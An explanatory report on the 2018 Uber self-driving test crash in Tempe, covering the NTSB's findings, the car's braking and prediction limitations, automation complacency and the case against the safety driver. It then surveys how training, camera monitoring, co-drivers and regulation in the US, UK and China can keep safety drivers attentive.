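The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the automated driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

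The NTSB ruled out poor knowledge of the automated driving system as a factor in the crash because the driver, Vasquez, "had received training and was knowledgeable" about how it worked. The agency also found no evidence of fatigue, and a police specialist saw no sign that she had taken drugs, although nobody tested her. The NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

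The crash is an important case against relying on training alone. Vasquez, a professional safety driver, had learned about the system's limitations and practised for jaywalkers, but she failed to see one because she was looking at something else.

But NTSB's finding concerns her knowledge in general. Neither the final report nor the operations report records whether Uber had told its drivers about the limitations that mattered that night:

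- The ADS did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.
- It discarded an object's earlier positions when it changed the classification.
- It suppressed braking for one second in an emergency, without an alert at the start.
- It would not brake hard if a collision had become unavoidable.

In the operations report, NTSB describes training in which drivers learned to recognise jaywalkers and be ready to take control, but a trainee could do this well without learning that the ADS was poor at predicting where jaywalkers would go. Drivers also told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers while the vehicle was in automated mode. Because the ADS could sometimes predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, some drivers may have seen it respond correctly.

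Drivers also attended a briefing on testing or software upgrades during each shift, where someone may have mentioned the suppressed braking. After the crash, an internal audit recommended more training to improve drivers' "overall knowledge of the vehicle and self-driving system", but the recommendation does not identify particular gaps.

Drivers needed to know about the suppression because, according to the automation report, they were the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. A driver who did not know might wait for the car to act. About 19 minutes before the crash, the ADS alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. There is no evidence that this led her to expect a warning before every failure.

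The public could also easily misunderstand the alert. Fortune (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary report as stating that the system was "not designed to alert the operator". The more precise final report states that an alert did sound, but far too late.

Even if Vasquez did not know about the suppressed braking, her not knowing probably did not cause the crash. She was looking down when the suppression began, so the knowledge could have helped only if it had persuaded her to put the phone away earlier. It might not have, because she already had good reasons to do that, including a company rule under which she could lose her job.

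However, the Volvo track experiments suggest that drivers can over-trust a system even when they know its limits. NTSB cites a NASA report's definition of complacency, which involves "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". By this definition, a complacent driver has a false belief about the system. NTSB also draws on a definition based only on insufficient attention. NTSB does not say what Vasquez thought the car would do if someone crossed in front of it.

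The evidence for complacency is also indirect. The NTSB gives detailed figures for where Vasquez looked during one drive but none for her earlier shifts, so its report doesn't show whether she watched the road closely at first and gradually stopped. Her behaviour fits complacency, but it would also fit a driver who had watched television on her shifts from the start.

### What 73 completed runs could show

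In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, asked why anyone would behave as Vasquez did. He noted that she had made the same trip successfully 73 times, and blamed automation complacency.

The rule of three is a quick way to see how little a clean record of this length proves. Suppose the ADS has the same probability *p* of a dangerous failure on every run. The chance of completing *n* runs without one is then:

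(1 − *p*)^*n*

The rule gives the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. For *n* runs, this rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 73 runs it is about 4 per cent, so Vasquez's record would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a dangerous failure as often as once every 25 runs, or 280 miles. If the true rate were 1 per cent, she would have had a 48 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

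This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Her 73 runs were free of dangerous failures. NTSB reports that she completed them, but does not say whether she ever had to take over to prevent a crash. Any such takeover would raise the upper limit.
- Each run carried the same risk, independently of the others. In reality, Uber kept changing the software, and traffic varied from one evening to the next.
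- She would have noticed every failure. If she often looked down for a third of a drive, she could have missed some.

After 73 clean runs, Ana, the imaginary driver who used Bayes' rule, would estimate the failure rate at 1/75, or 1.3 per cent. Her estimate is an average, so it is lower than the 4 per cent limit, which is the highest rate the evidence reasonably allows, but neither figure would justify looking away from the road.

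Uber's fleet had covered this route about 50,000 times, so the company had much more evidence than any of its drivers. If a failure like the one that killed Herzberg happened once in 50,000 runs, a driver who completed 73 runs would have about a 0.15 per cent chance of encountering it. One death is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and attentive drivers may have prevented other deaths. But a driver could learn almost nothing about such a rare failure from personal experience, and would have to hear about it from the company.

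The rule of three also can't show what Vasquez concluded from her 73 runs. She may have decided that the car was safe, or she may never have thought about it.

### One driver and unwatched footage

When Vasquez started training, each Uber test car carried two people. The driver watched the road, and a second employee used a laptop to record anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. Vasquez switched to working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

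Uber said that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. Landsberg suggested another reason, that the tests had been going well. If he was right, Uber relaxed its supervision as the car improved, which Koopman and Osyk warn companies against.

The NTSB accepted that the tablet made recording easier, but found that the driver now had more to do and had to look away from the road to use it. A second person could also have spotted the hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. A colleague in the next seat would probably have made it much harder for Vasquez to watch a television show, whatever she believed about the ADS.

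Uber also had a camera in each car that recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Uber told investigators that managers made random checks, but it kept no record of how often and admitted that they usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash.

Even with these limited checks, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its written policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while driving. Because most checks followed a report, these cases do not show how common phone use was, but managers had clear evidence that some drivers broke the ban.

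The Tempe centre had 254 safety drivers, 16 supervisors and 40 cars. Uber's testing division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, and its head of operations handled safety as an additional duty. The NTSB concluded that this weak safety culture contributed to Vasquez's long distraction.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its public road tests the day after the crash. It closed the Tempe operation in May 2018 and resumed testing that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

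| Problem in Tempe | Change |
|---|---|
| The ADS did not expect jaywalkers and discarded their earlier positions | It can now predict that a pedestrian will cross midblock, and it keeps earlier positions after a change of classification |
| The ADS suppressed emergency braking | It brakes without the one-second delay, even if it can only reduce the force of the impact |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | It stays on while the ADS is driving |
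| One person drove and recorded events | Two people travel in each car, and the one in the driver's seat only supervises |
| Managers rarely reviewed footage | A camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor |
| Drivers could work at the wheel for up to 10 hours | They spend at most 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 |
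| It is unclear which limitations drivers had learned | At least 30 hours of instruction and assessment, including on the limitations of both the ADS and Volvo's systems |

Uber simulated the crash using the September 2018 version of its software. The simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but the engineers knew about the crash when they changed the software, so the test does not show how well the new version would handle failures nobody had yet seen.

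Uber's changes after the crash covered the car, the drivers' knowledge and their attention. The NTSB welcomed them but described the new supervision as only a start on fixing the earlier failings. Because Uber introduced the changes together and also moved to a short, slow route, no one could tell from its later safety record which change helped most.

### The criminal case and the dispute over blame

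Tempe police concluded in a 318-page report that the crash was "entirely avoidable", according to AZ Bike Law's *Uber driver streaming Hulu prior to deadly self-driving crash in Tempe*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. They brought no criminal charges against Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). The plea agreement allowed the court to reduce the offence from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* notes that the original charge carried a prison sentence of at least one year.

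Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury had to consider what Uber had taught her about the car or how much attention a person can reasonably give to supervising one. The plea settled her criminal liability, but a company can contribute to a crash without being convicted of a crime. Gizmodo nevertheless treated the plea as an answer to the debate over blame, with the human at fault. The NTSB's findings do not assign legal blame.

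Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB was inconsistent. He agrees with its emphasis on how repeating the same route reduces vigilance, and he considers this loss inevitable. He therefore finds it inexplicable that the NTSB named Vasquez as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the driver's mind. Elsewhere in the review, on the website Visual Expert, he criticises the Tempe police for ignoring evidence that people respond less well when they supervise a car than when they drive it.

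Vasquez chose to stream a show for the whole trip, which broke a rule she knew. Green's objection would be stronger if her mind had wandered while she was watching the road, because nobody can prevent every lapse of that kind, and a company that depends on perfect vigilance has a poor safety plan.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an *Arizona State Law Journal* article, questions whether anyone could reasonably respond instantly in such a situation. That doubt is fair for the final second, when Vasquez looked up with almost no time left, but less persuasive for the seconds before, when an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg and started to brake.

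Vasquez's choice does not excuse Uber, which chose to rely mainly on one person for protection against a car that would not always brake in an emergency. The company had already caught other drivers using their phones, and it owned the camera that recorded Vasquez looking down for 26.5 seconds. If she had done this on earlier shifts, a supervisor could have found out by watching the footage.

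## Training and supervision that keep drivers informed and attentive

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software, training and supervision together, so no one can tell from its later record which change works. Many of the similar measures available to other companies appear in the voluntary guidance that AVSC issued in November 2019, which covers safety drivers' work from recruitment to the report at the end of each shift. The guidance includes no data on whether its recommendations reduce missed interventions. For most measures, the evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of driver or from reasoning about what the measure could change.

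### Briefings on particular limitations

A good briefing corrects drivers' false beliefs before they set off. AVSC wants drivers to learn about limitations in the car's sensors (such as a camera that low sun can blind), control (such as a cap on how hard the car may brake) and behaviour (such as a failure to account for pedestrians crossing midblock). In Tempe, the radar detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, so a lesson about sensors would not have explained why the car was about to hit her. A company that concentrates on sensors because they are the easiest to explain could leave its drivers unprepared for such a failure.

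AVSC also recommends a written list of known limitations. At least once a day, a manager should go through it with the crew, along with recent software changes, the route, road conditions and the weather forecast. The manager can then explain how the limitations apply to that day's drive. For example, telling a crew that the camera may miss pedestrians when they drive west along a shopping street late in the afternoon is more useful than telling them that it works poorly in low sun.

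The cruise control experiment is the best evidence for briefings, since drivers who had learned the limits in detail intervened sooner. But drivers can stop listening if the list of limits gets too long, and those who know a limit may still wait for the car to act, as many did on Volvo's track. Briefings should therefore also tell drivers when to intervene instead of waiting for the car.

In the earlier example of a car travelling at 50 km/h, reacting and braking took 28 metres. A company could tell its drivers to brake if the car has not begun to slow 40 metres before a pedestrian in its lane, which leaves 12 metres to spare. The engineers would lose some data under this rule. The ADS in that example would have started braking at 32 metres, but the driver would brake first, so the engineers would not learn whether the ADS would have braked on its own.

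### Failures staged on a closed course

Trainees can learn on a closed course what a failure looks and feels like. AVSC recommends that they first supervise the car through scripted encounters with human actors, where the instructors know what the car will do. It recommends fault injection next, in which instructors create situations the car cannot handle, or degrade part of the system, so that the trainee has to take over. Trainees can then compare the failure with the normal behaviour they have seen.

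AVSC also accepts simulators for dangerous scenarios and fault injection, but notes that they cannot reproduce everything about driving, especially how it feels.

Drivers will probably remember failures staged in training, because they tend to remember what has startled them. But one staged failure may not prepare them for others. In Volvo's study, some participants who had seen one error were still unprepared for another. A course therefore needs to stage several kinds of failure, including some that come without a warning.

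Trainees also know why they are on the track, so they are probably more alert there than they will be six months into the job. An instructor can reduce this problem with a long session in which the car behaves correctly forty times and fails once, at a moment the trainee cannot predict.

### Driving with a mentor

AVSC's initial training ends on public roads under supervision. The trainee may first ride as a co-driver or passenger, watching an experienced driver, before taking the driver's seat in increasingly complex traffic.

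A mentor can correct a mistaken belief that a lesson did not cover. If the car brakes late for a cyclist but stops in time, a novice may count it as a success. The mentor can point out that the braking was late and describe an occasion when the car did not stop. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles' regulations, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require an experienced driver to give trainees behind-the-wheel instruction in the system's capabilities and limitations.

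Mentors can also pass on bad habits. The bus operators in Oxfordshire gave their vehicle more and more time to correct itself, and a trainee sitting beside one of them late in the trial would have learned to do the same. California defines an experienced driver by licence history and by skill and knowledge in operating the technology, but sets no standard for how closely the person watches the road. A company could review a driver's recordings before making them a mentor.

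### Tests of understanding

A briefing may fail to correct a driver's mistaken beliefs. AVSC recommends a written test and an assessment on a closed course before anyone supervises a car in traffic. It also recommends re-evaluations that cover the current hardware and software.

A demanding written test can still measure little of what drivers know about the car's limits. The China Road Traffic Safety Association's *Competency requirements and specification for training and assessment of personnel* (2025) sets out a test of 100 questions with a pass mark of 90. For safety drivers in the car, 40 questions concern emergencies and 20 concern automated vehicles. The car's functions and performance limits are one of six topics within those 20. If the topics were weighted equally, only three or four questions would cover functions and limits, and a candidate could get them all wrong and still pass.

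The association also requires a practical test, in which candidates must take over successfully in complex or dangerous situations. A company could close the gap in the written test by requiring candidates to answer every question about a dangerous limitation correctly.

When an examiner asks "Does the car always yield to pedestrians?", the driver can tell which answer is wanted. The answer is harder to guess if the examiner stops a video of a street and asks what the car will do next, whether it will give a warning, and when the driver should brake. Even this test cannot establish what the driver will expect after half an hour of smooth driving.

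### A new briefing for each software release

Under AVSC's guidance, any change to the crew, vehicle or trip restarts the pre-trip procedure. For an update, support staff first complete regression testing to check that the new version has not broken anything that used to work. They then explain to the crew how the changes affect the car's behaviour and which recurring faults remain.

A driver can act on being told that "the car now brakes later for cyclists", but not on a path planner's version number. Several of the Chinese drivers said that their engineers could not describe a new version this precisely. Engineers can then at least tell drivers which parts of the software changed, so that drivers can treat everything that depends on those parts as untested. The company might also put a second person in each car for the first few days after the update.

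AVSC recommends re-evaluating drivers periodically but does not ask for a test after every software release. For most updates, a few questions about what has changed would be enough. A driver who cannot answer them should not supervise the new version until someone has explained the changes again. If updates arrive every day, the questions could become a formality, so companies may need to release software to the test fleet less often.

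### How one driver's report reaches the next crew

A company can warn all its drivers about a failure that only one of them has seen. AVSC recommends that after each trip the crew tell the engineers about anomalies and unfamiliar situations, and document every unplanned intervention. Staff log the problems for investigation, a separate team reviews new and unusual cases, and limitations go on the briefing list for later shifts.

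Suppose on Monday a driver has to brake because the car does not slow for someone stepping out from behind a bus. The driver reports it, and an engineer reviews the recording that evening. On Tuesday morning, every crew hears that the car may react late to people hidden by buses, and that drivers should cover the brake when passing a stop. On Thursday the engineers change the software. The warning should stay in place until testing shows the change works.

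This only works if drivers report what happens. Some may fear that a report will make them look incompetent, and nobody can report a failure they did not notice. Recordings can supply some of the missing information. The November 2023 version of the UK Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* recommends that trial vehicles record every intervention and its time. Engineers could compare this record with the drivers' reports and ask about any takeover that nobody mentioned. They would still have to search the sensor data for occasions when the driver should have intervened but did not.

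### Cameras that watch the driver

Cameras can detect lapses of attention, which a briefing cannot do. AVSC recommends that companies monitor and record their safety drivers and warn them in real time. The warnings may cover alertness, gaze, head position and whether the hands are near the wheel. The monitoring system should be mature technology, so that the company is not testing two unproven systems in traffic at once. AVSC expects monitoring to become more important as failures become rarer, which is consistent with Koopman and Osyk's argument.

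The Volvo experiments suggest that alerts can shorten long glances away from the road but do little for a driver who is watching an obstacle and expects the car to avoid it.

An alert may also come too late. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 47 metres in the 3.4 seconds that Volvo's researchers allowed before a warning, nearly the whole distance to the pedestrian in the earlier example. A camera can discourage drivers from habitually looking away, but it cannot be relied on to prevent a crash when a driver looks away at the wrong moment.

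A shorter limit would catch more dangerous glances but also cause more false alarms. If a driver makes 200 legitimate glances an hour at mirrors and displays, and the camera wrongly flags 2 per cent of them, the driver gets four false alarms an hour. If the driver also makes two dangerous glances an hour and the camera catches both, two out of three alarms are false. Drivers may start to ignore the alarm. They may also check their mirrors less often to avoid setting it off, which would be risky in a car that tends to brake suddenly in front of other traffic.

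### Reviewing the footage

Footage can show a supervisor patterns that a single alert does not, such as a driver looking down for a third of every trip. AVSC recommends periodic review of footage if the monitoring system has no real-time alerts.

Infrequent checks take a long time to catch a driver who only occasionally breaks the rules. If a driver uses a phone on one shift in ten, and a supervisor reviews one shift in five at random, the supervisor will catch the driver once in 50 shifts on average. Watching all the video is impractical, since 40 cars each driving six hours a day would produce 240 hours of it a day. A company can instead have software flag long glances away from the road for a person to judge.

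Continuous recording also puts employees under close surveillance. Drivers in the Chinese city of Shantou cannot refuse it, because the municipal government's *道路测试与示范应用主体、驾驶人及车辆相关要求* requires test cars to record video and sound inside the cabin. The cars must save at least 90 seconds from before and after a crash or failure, and keep the data for at least a year. In the UK, the Department for Transport reminds companies that data protection law applies to recordings that identify people. Companies must use the data fairly, store it securely and keep it no longer than necessary.

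Surveillance can harm safety if drivers think that any sign of tiredness will be held against them. A tired driver might then hide their fatigue instead of asking for a break, which AVSC wants drivers to feel free to do. One solution is to tell drivers in advance that phone use will lead to discipline, but signs of drowsiness will lead only to rest.

### A second crew member

A second person can take notes, watch the system's display and speak up when the driver looks away. AVSC recommends two-person crews for early testing, and either person should be free to raise a concern. AVSC would ban both from using personal devices while the ADS is driving and limit their conversation to the safe operation of the car. The NTSB's findings in Tempe support having a second person, although no one has measured how many crashes this prevents.

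The benefit of adding a co-driver depends on whether the two people miss different failures. Suppose a driver working alone misses 5 per cent of failures, and a co-driver would miss 20 per cent. If their lapses are unrelated and the co-driver can always speak up in time, the pair would miss only 1 per cent.

A driver may watch less closely when a colleague is also watching. If a driver who misses 5 per cent of failures alone missed 15 per cent with a colleague, and the colleague caught four-fifths of those, the pair would miss 3 per cent. The pair would miss more than the driver alone only if the driver's own misses rose above 25 per cent.

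A co-driver also helps less when both people hold the same false belief. Suppose the driver still misses 5 per cent of failures, half of them because the driver expects the car to cope, and the co-driver always expects the same. The co-driver then catches none of that half and 80 per cent of the rest, so the pair again misses 3 per cent of failures. A second crew member therefore helps more with wandering attention than with a false belief that everyone at the company holds.

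A co-driver's warning takes time to say and understand. A co-driver who sees a pedestrian one second before impact can do almost nothing. Crews can save some of this time by agreeing on a single word that means "brake now".

### Breaks and shift limits

AVSC suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the roads and the maturity of the system. It acknowledges that no definitive research exists on shift limits for safety drivers, and points companies to US limits in other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots, 11 hours at the wheel for truck drivers carrying cargo, and 12-hour shifts for railway staff.

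Those limits are a poor guide to how long someone can supervise automation. A truck driver steers throughout the 11 hours, but a safety driver may do nothing for long stretches, and people begin to miss rare events well before they are physically tired. The Chinese drivers typically drove for no more than an hour at a time, which seems safer for a mature prototype on quiet roads.

Two qualified drivers can also swap seats during a shift, which gives each a change of task while the car stays on the road. Under AVSC's guidance, they would repeat the pre-trip checks after a swap. Breaks and swaps do little to reduce complacency.

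### Planned test events

A company can counter complacency by regularly exposing drivers to failures. AVSC recommends frequent training at random times to test drivers' responses and make them more aware of their own attention. It also recommends refresher courses with fault injection and evasive manoeuvres, because drivers seldom practise these on the road. It rules out injecting faults on public roads, where a driver who missed one could hurt somebody.

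The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and others gives this measure some support, because people were more alert to errors when the automation's reliability varied. Occasional track days on which the system performs badly might have a similar effect on safety drivers, but the experiment lasted hours rather than the months that a safety driver works.

Test events also let a company measure how often its drivers miss failures. By the rule of three, though, a driver who catches all 20 staged failures could still have a true miss rate of up to 15 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, a company would need about 300 events without a miss, so it would have to pool results from many drivers. Drivers who know they are on a test track will probably do better there than in ordinary traffic.

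On public roads, the company could check attention with harmless prompts, such as a light that the driver has to acknowledge. A quick response shows that the driver is awake, but not whether they would notice the car failing without an alert. A prompt that requires a glance at the dashboard also distracts the driver.

### Warnings and displays of uncertainty

Developers can also change the car to make supervision easier. The Department for Transport recommends that the car clearly show whether it is in manual or automated mode, and sound a warning whenever the technology under trial malfunctions. If a driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car should slow down, stop or move to a safe place.

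These measures help with failures that the system detects. Drivers who hear a warning for every dead sensor may assume they are safe when they hear none. To limit this, a company can teach drivers which failures produce no warning and include those failures in every practice session. The department's code accounts for this problem, since it calls for the safety driver to be ready even if the system never signals for help.

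A more informative display shows the objects that the car has detected. If the driver can see a pedestrian through the windscreen but not on the screen, the car has probably not detected them. The display can also mark objects that the software cannot classify reliably. In Tempe, such a display could have shown the software's changing classifications of Herzberg long before the alert sounded.

Vasquez would have noticed a display of the system's uncertainty only if she had been looking at it or had heard a sound. But software may reclassify harmless objects many times in an ordinary drive, and drivers would soon ignore a sound that played each time. A visual display also draws the driver's attention from the road, so it may work best in front of a co-driver, who can tell the driver about a doubtful object. No display can express uncertainty about a pedestrian the system has not detected,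 and a screen with no warning could give the driver false confidence.

### Independent emergency braking

Emergency braking can protect people when both the ADS and the driver have failed. It helps most when it has its own sensors and software, because a system that shares a camera with the ADS may miss the same pedestrian. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash show how much such a system could help under ideal conditions.

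Knowing that the car has emergency braking gives a driver another reason to relax, and each time it stops the car safely, the driver may feel less need to watch. The company can discourage this by recording every activation as a missed takeover and reviewing it with the driver as seriously as a minor crash. Drivers also need to know which crashes the system cannot prevent. For example, it may work only within a certain range of speeds or not respond to crossing traffic.

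An additional braking system can also brake for something that is not there, which could injure the driver or cause a rear-end collision. Engineers have to set its threshold high enough to avoid this, so it will sometimes brake too late.

*Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (PAS 1881) is a specification from the UK standards body BSI. Companies that follow it assure that the driver's controls override the ADS when needed, including in an emergency, because an attentive driver cannot act as a safeguard if the car does not respond promptly to the brake pedal.

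### Law and voluntary guidance in 2026

Most of these measures are recommendations, so a company can generally test without following them, although a court or regulator may ask why it did not.

The main technical standard for safety drivers in the United States is SAE International's *J3018* (2020). The December 2020 revision is still current, according to a listing of SAE standards. It added content from AVSC's guidance and changed J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice, which gives the advice more standing but does not make it law. J3018 covers prototypes at Levels 3 to 5, while AVSC's guidance addresses only Levels 4 and 5.

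The British counterpart, BSI's *PAS 1884* (2021), is also voluntary. It gives guidance on selecting and training safety operators, and on skills tests and refresher courses. It defines the company's responsibility for maintaining operators' skills. According to BSI's guide *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*, PAS 1884 applies to operators both inside and outside the vehicle.

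British law requires only a driver or operator who is ready, able and willing to take control, a roadworthy vehicle, and insurance for a trial, which doesn't need a permit. Existing traffic law still applies in automated mode, including the ban on drivers viewing a screen for anything unrelated to the journey. The Department for Transport's guidance covers training on the system's limitations and monitoring of drivers' attention. Failing to follow that guidance is not automatically an offence, but it may affect liability in legal proceedings.

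The government has since revised the code. According to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), the latest changes, dated 24 June 2026, "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", so anyone planning a trial should not rely on the 2023 wording.

California goes further by making knowledge of the limitations a legal condition of testing. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state approved new rules on 28 April 2026, some effective immediately and others later. The requirement to know the limitations already appeared in an earlier version of the State of California's *California Code of Regulations*. The new text also requires drivers to be able to operate the vehicle safely in conditions it can reasonably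 be expected to encounter, as well as those in which the company tests it.

Under the California DMV's rules, a company must also give the department an outline of its training course and report any material change within ten business days. The company must match the instruction to the driver's experience and the maturity of the technology. It certifies that each driver has completed the course, but the provisions on test drivers do not require an exam on the technology's limitations, simulator training or a camera. A loosely worded clause requires the driver to have situational awareness or be actively monitoring the vehicle and able to take over, and the "or" leaves some doubt about whether the driver must watch continuously.

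China combines national rules, local rules and voluntary standards. Its national trial rules for road testing date from 2021. They still applied in May 2026, when the Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）* (2026) cited them as a basis for new rules on motorway testing. A month earlier, three ministries had called for "regulated and orderly road testing" (CGTN, 2026).

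Shantou's rules require drivers to complete the testing company's training, know the test procedures and be able to handle emergencies. They do not expressly require the company to teach the car's limitations. The China Road Traffic Safety Association's standard does require this, but it is not a law. It took effect on 5 September 2025 and replaced a version from 2023. Police researchers, carmakers and technology companies, including Baidu, helped draft it.

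| Text | Status | Teaching limitations | Simulator training | Monitoring the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVSC guidance, 2019 | Voluntary | In class, on the track and in daily briefings | Optional, for dangerous scenarios and faults | Recommended, with alerts or periodic review |
| UK code, 2023 text | Mostly guidance; revised in June 2026 | Drivers should understand limitations "as completely as possible" | No specific recommendation; prefers track experience | Recommends a process to detect distraction and inattention |
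| California's test-driver rules, 2026 | Law | Drivers must know them; an experienced driver must teach them at the wheel | Not required | No camera required |
| Shantou's rules | Local rules | Not expressly required | Not mentioned | Video and sound recording required |
| China Road Traffic Safety Association standard, 2025 | Voluntary | Part of the training and written test | Allowed for dangerous takeovers; training mainly in real vehicles | Not covered |

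AVSC and the Chinese association give simulators the least attention. Neither asks a company to check that its simulated car fails in the same ways as the real one, or that some simulated failures come without warning. A company could follow either document and still train its drivers on a simulated car that seems more reliable than the real one.

### What developers disclose

Developers can show that they take these measures seriously without revealing how well their drivers perform. In December 2021, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited the developer Argo AI's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. Such an audit can confirm that a company has suitable procedures, but not that its drivers catch more failures as a result. Uber and Waymo joined the consortium in February 2023, but membership does not require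 a company to publish anything about its drivers.

Britain's Department for Transport encourages more openness. Its guidance recommends that companies publish a shortened version of their safety case, the documented argument that a trial is safe. The full version should cover driver training. The department also suggests that companies consider how to measure their safety drivers' performance, but it does not specifically ask them to publish the results. Uber's figures on drivers who broke its phone rules became public through the NTSB's investigation of a fatal crash.

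California collects more data about the cars than about the people supervising them. A company that wants to test without a driver must first complete at least 50,000 automated miles with one, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and report the system failures, collisions and hard braking from the preceding year. The California DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from driving reliably. A company could report every such failure without stating how quickly the driver responded or whether the driver was watching.

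To show that its supervision works, a developer would have to publish how many failures it staged, how many its drivers missed, and how both figures changed as the software improved. It would also have to report how many of the staged failures came without a warning to the driver.
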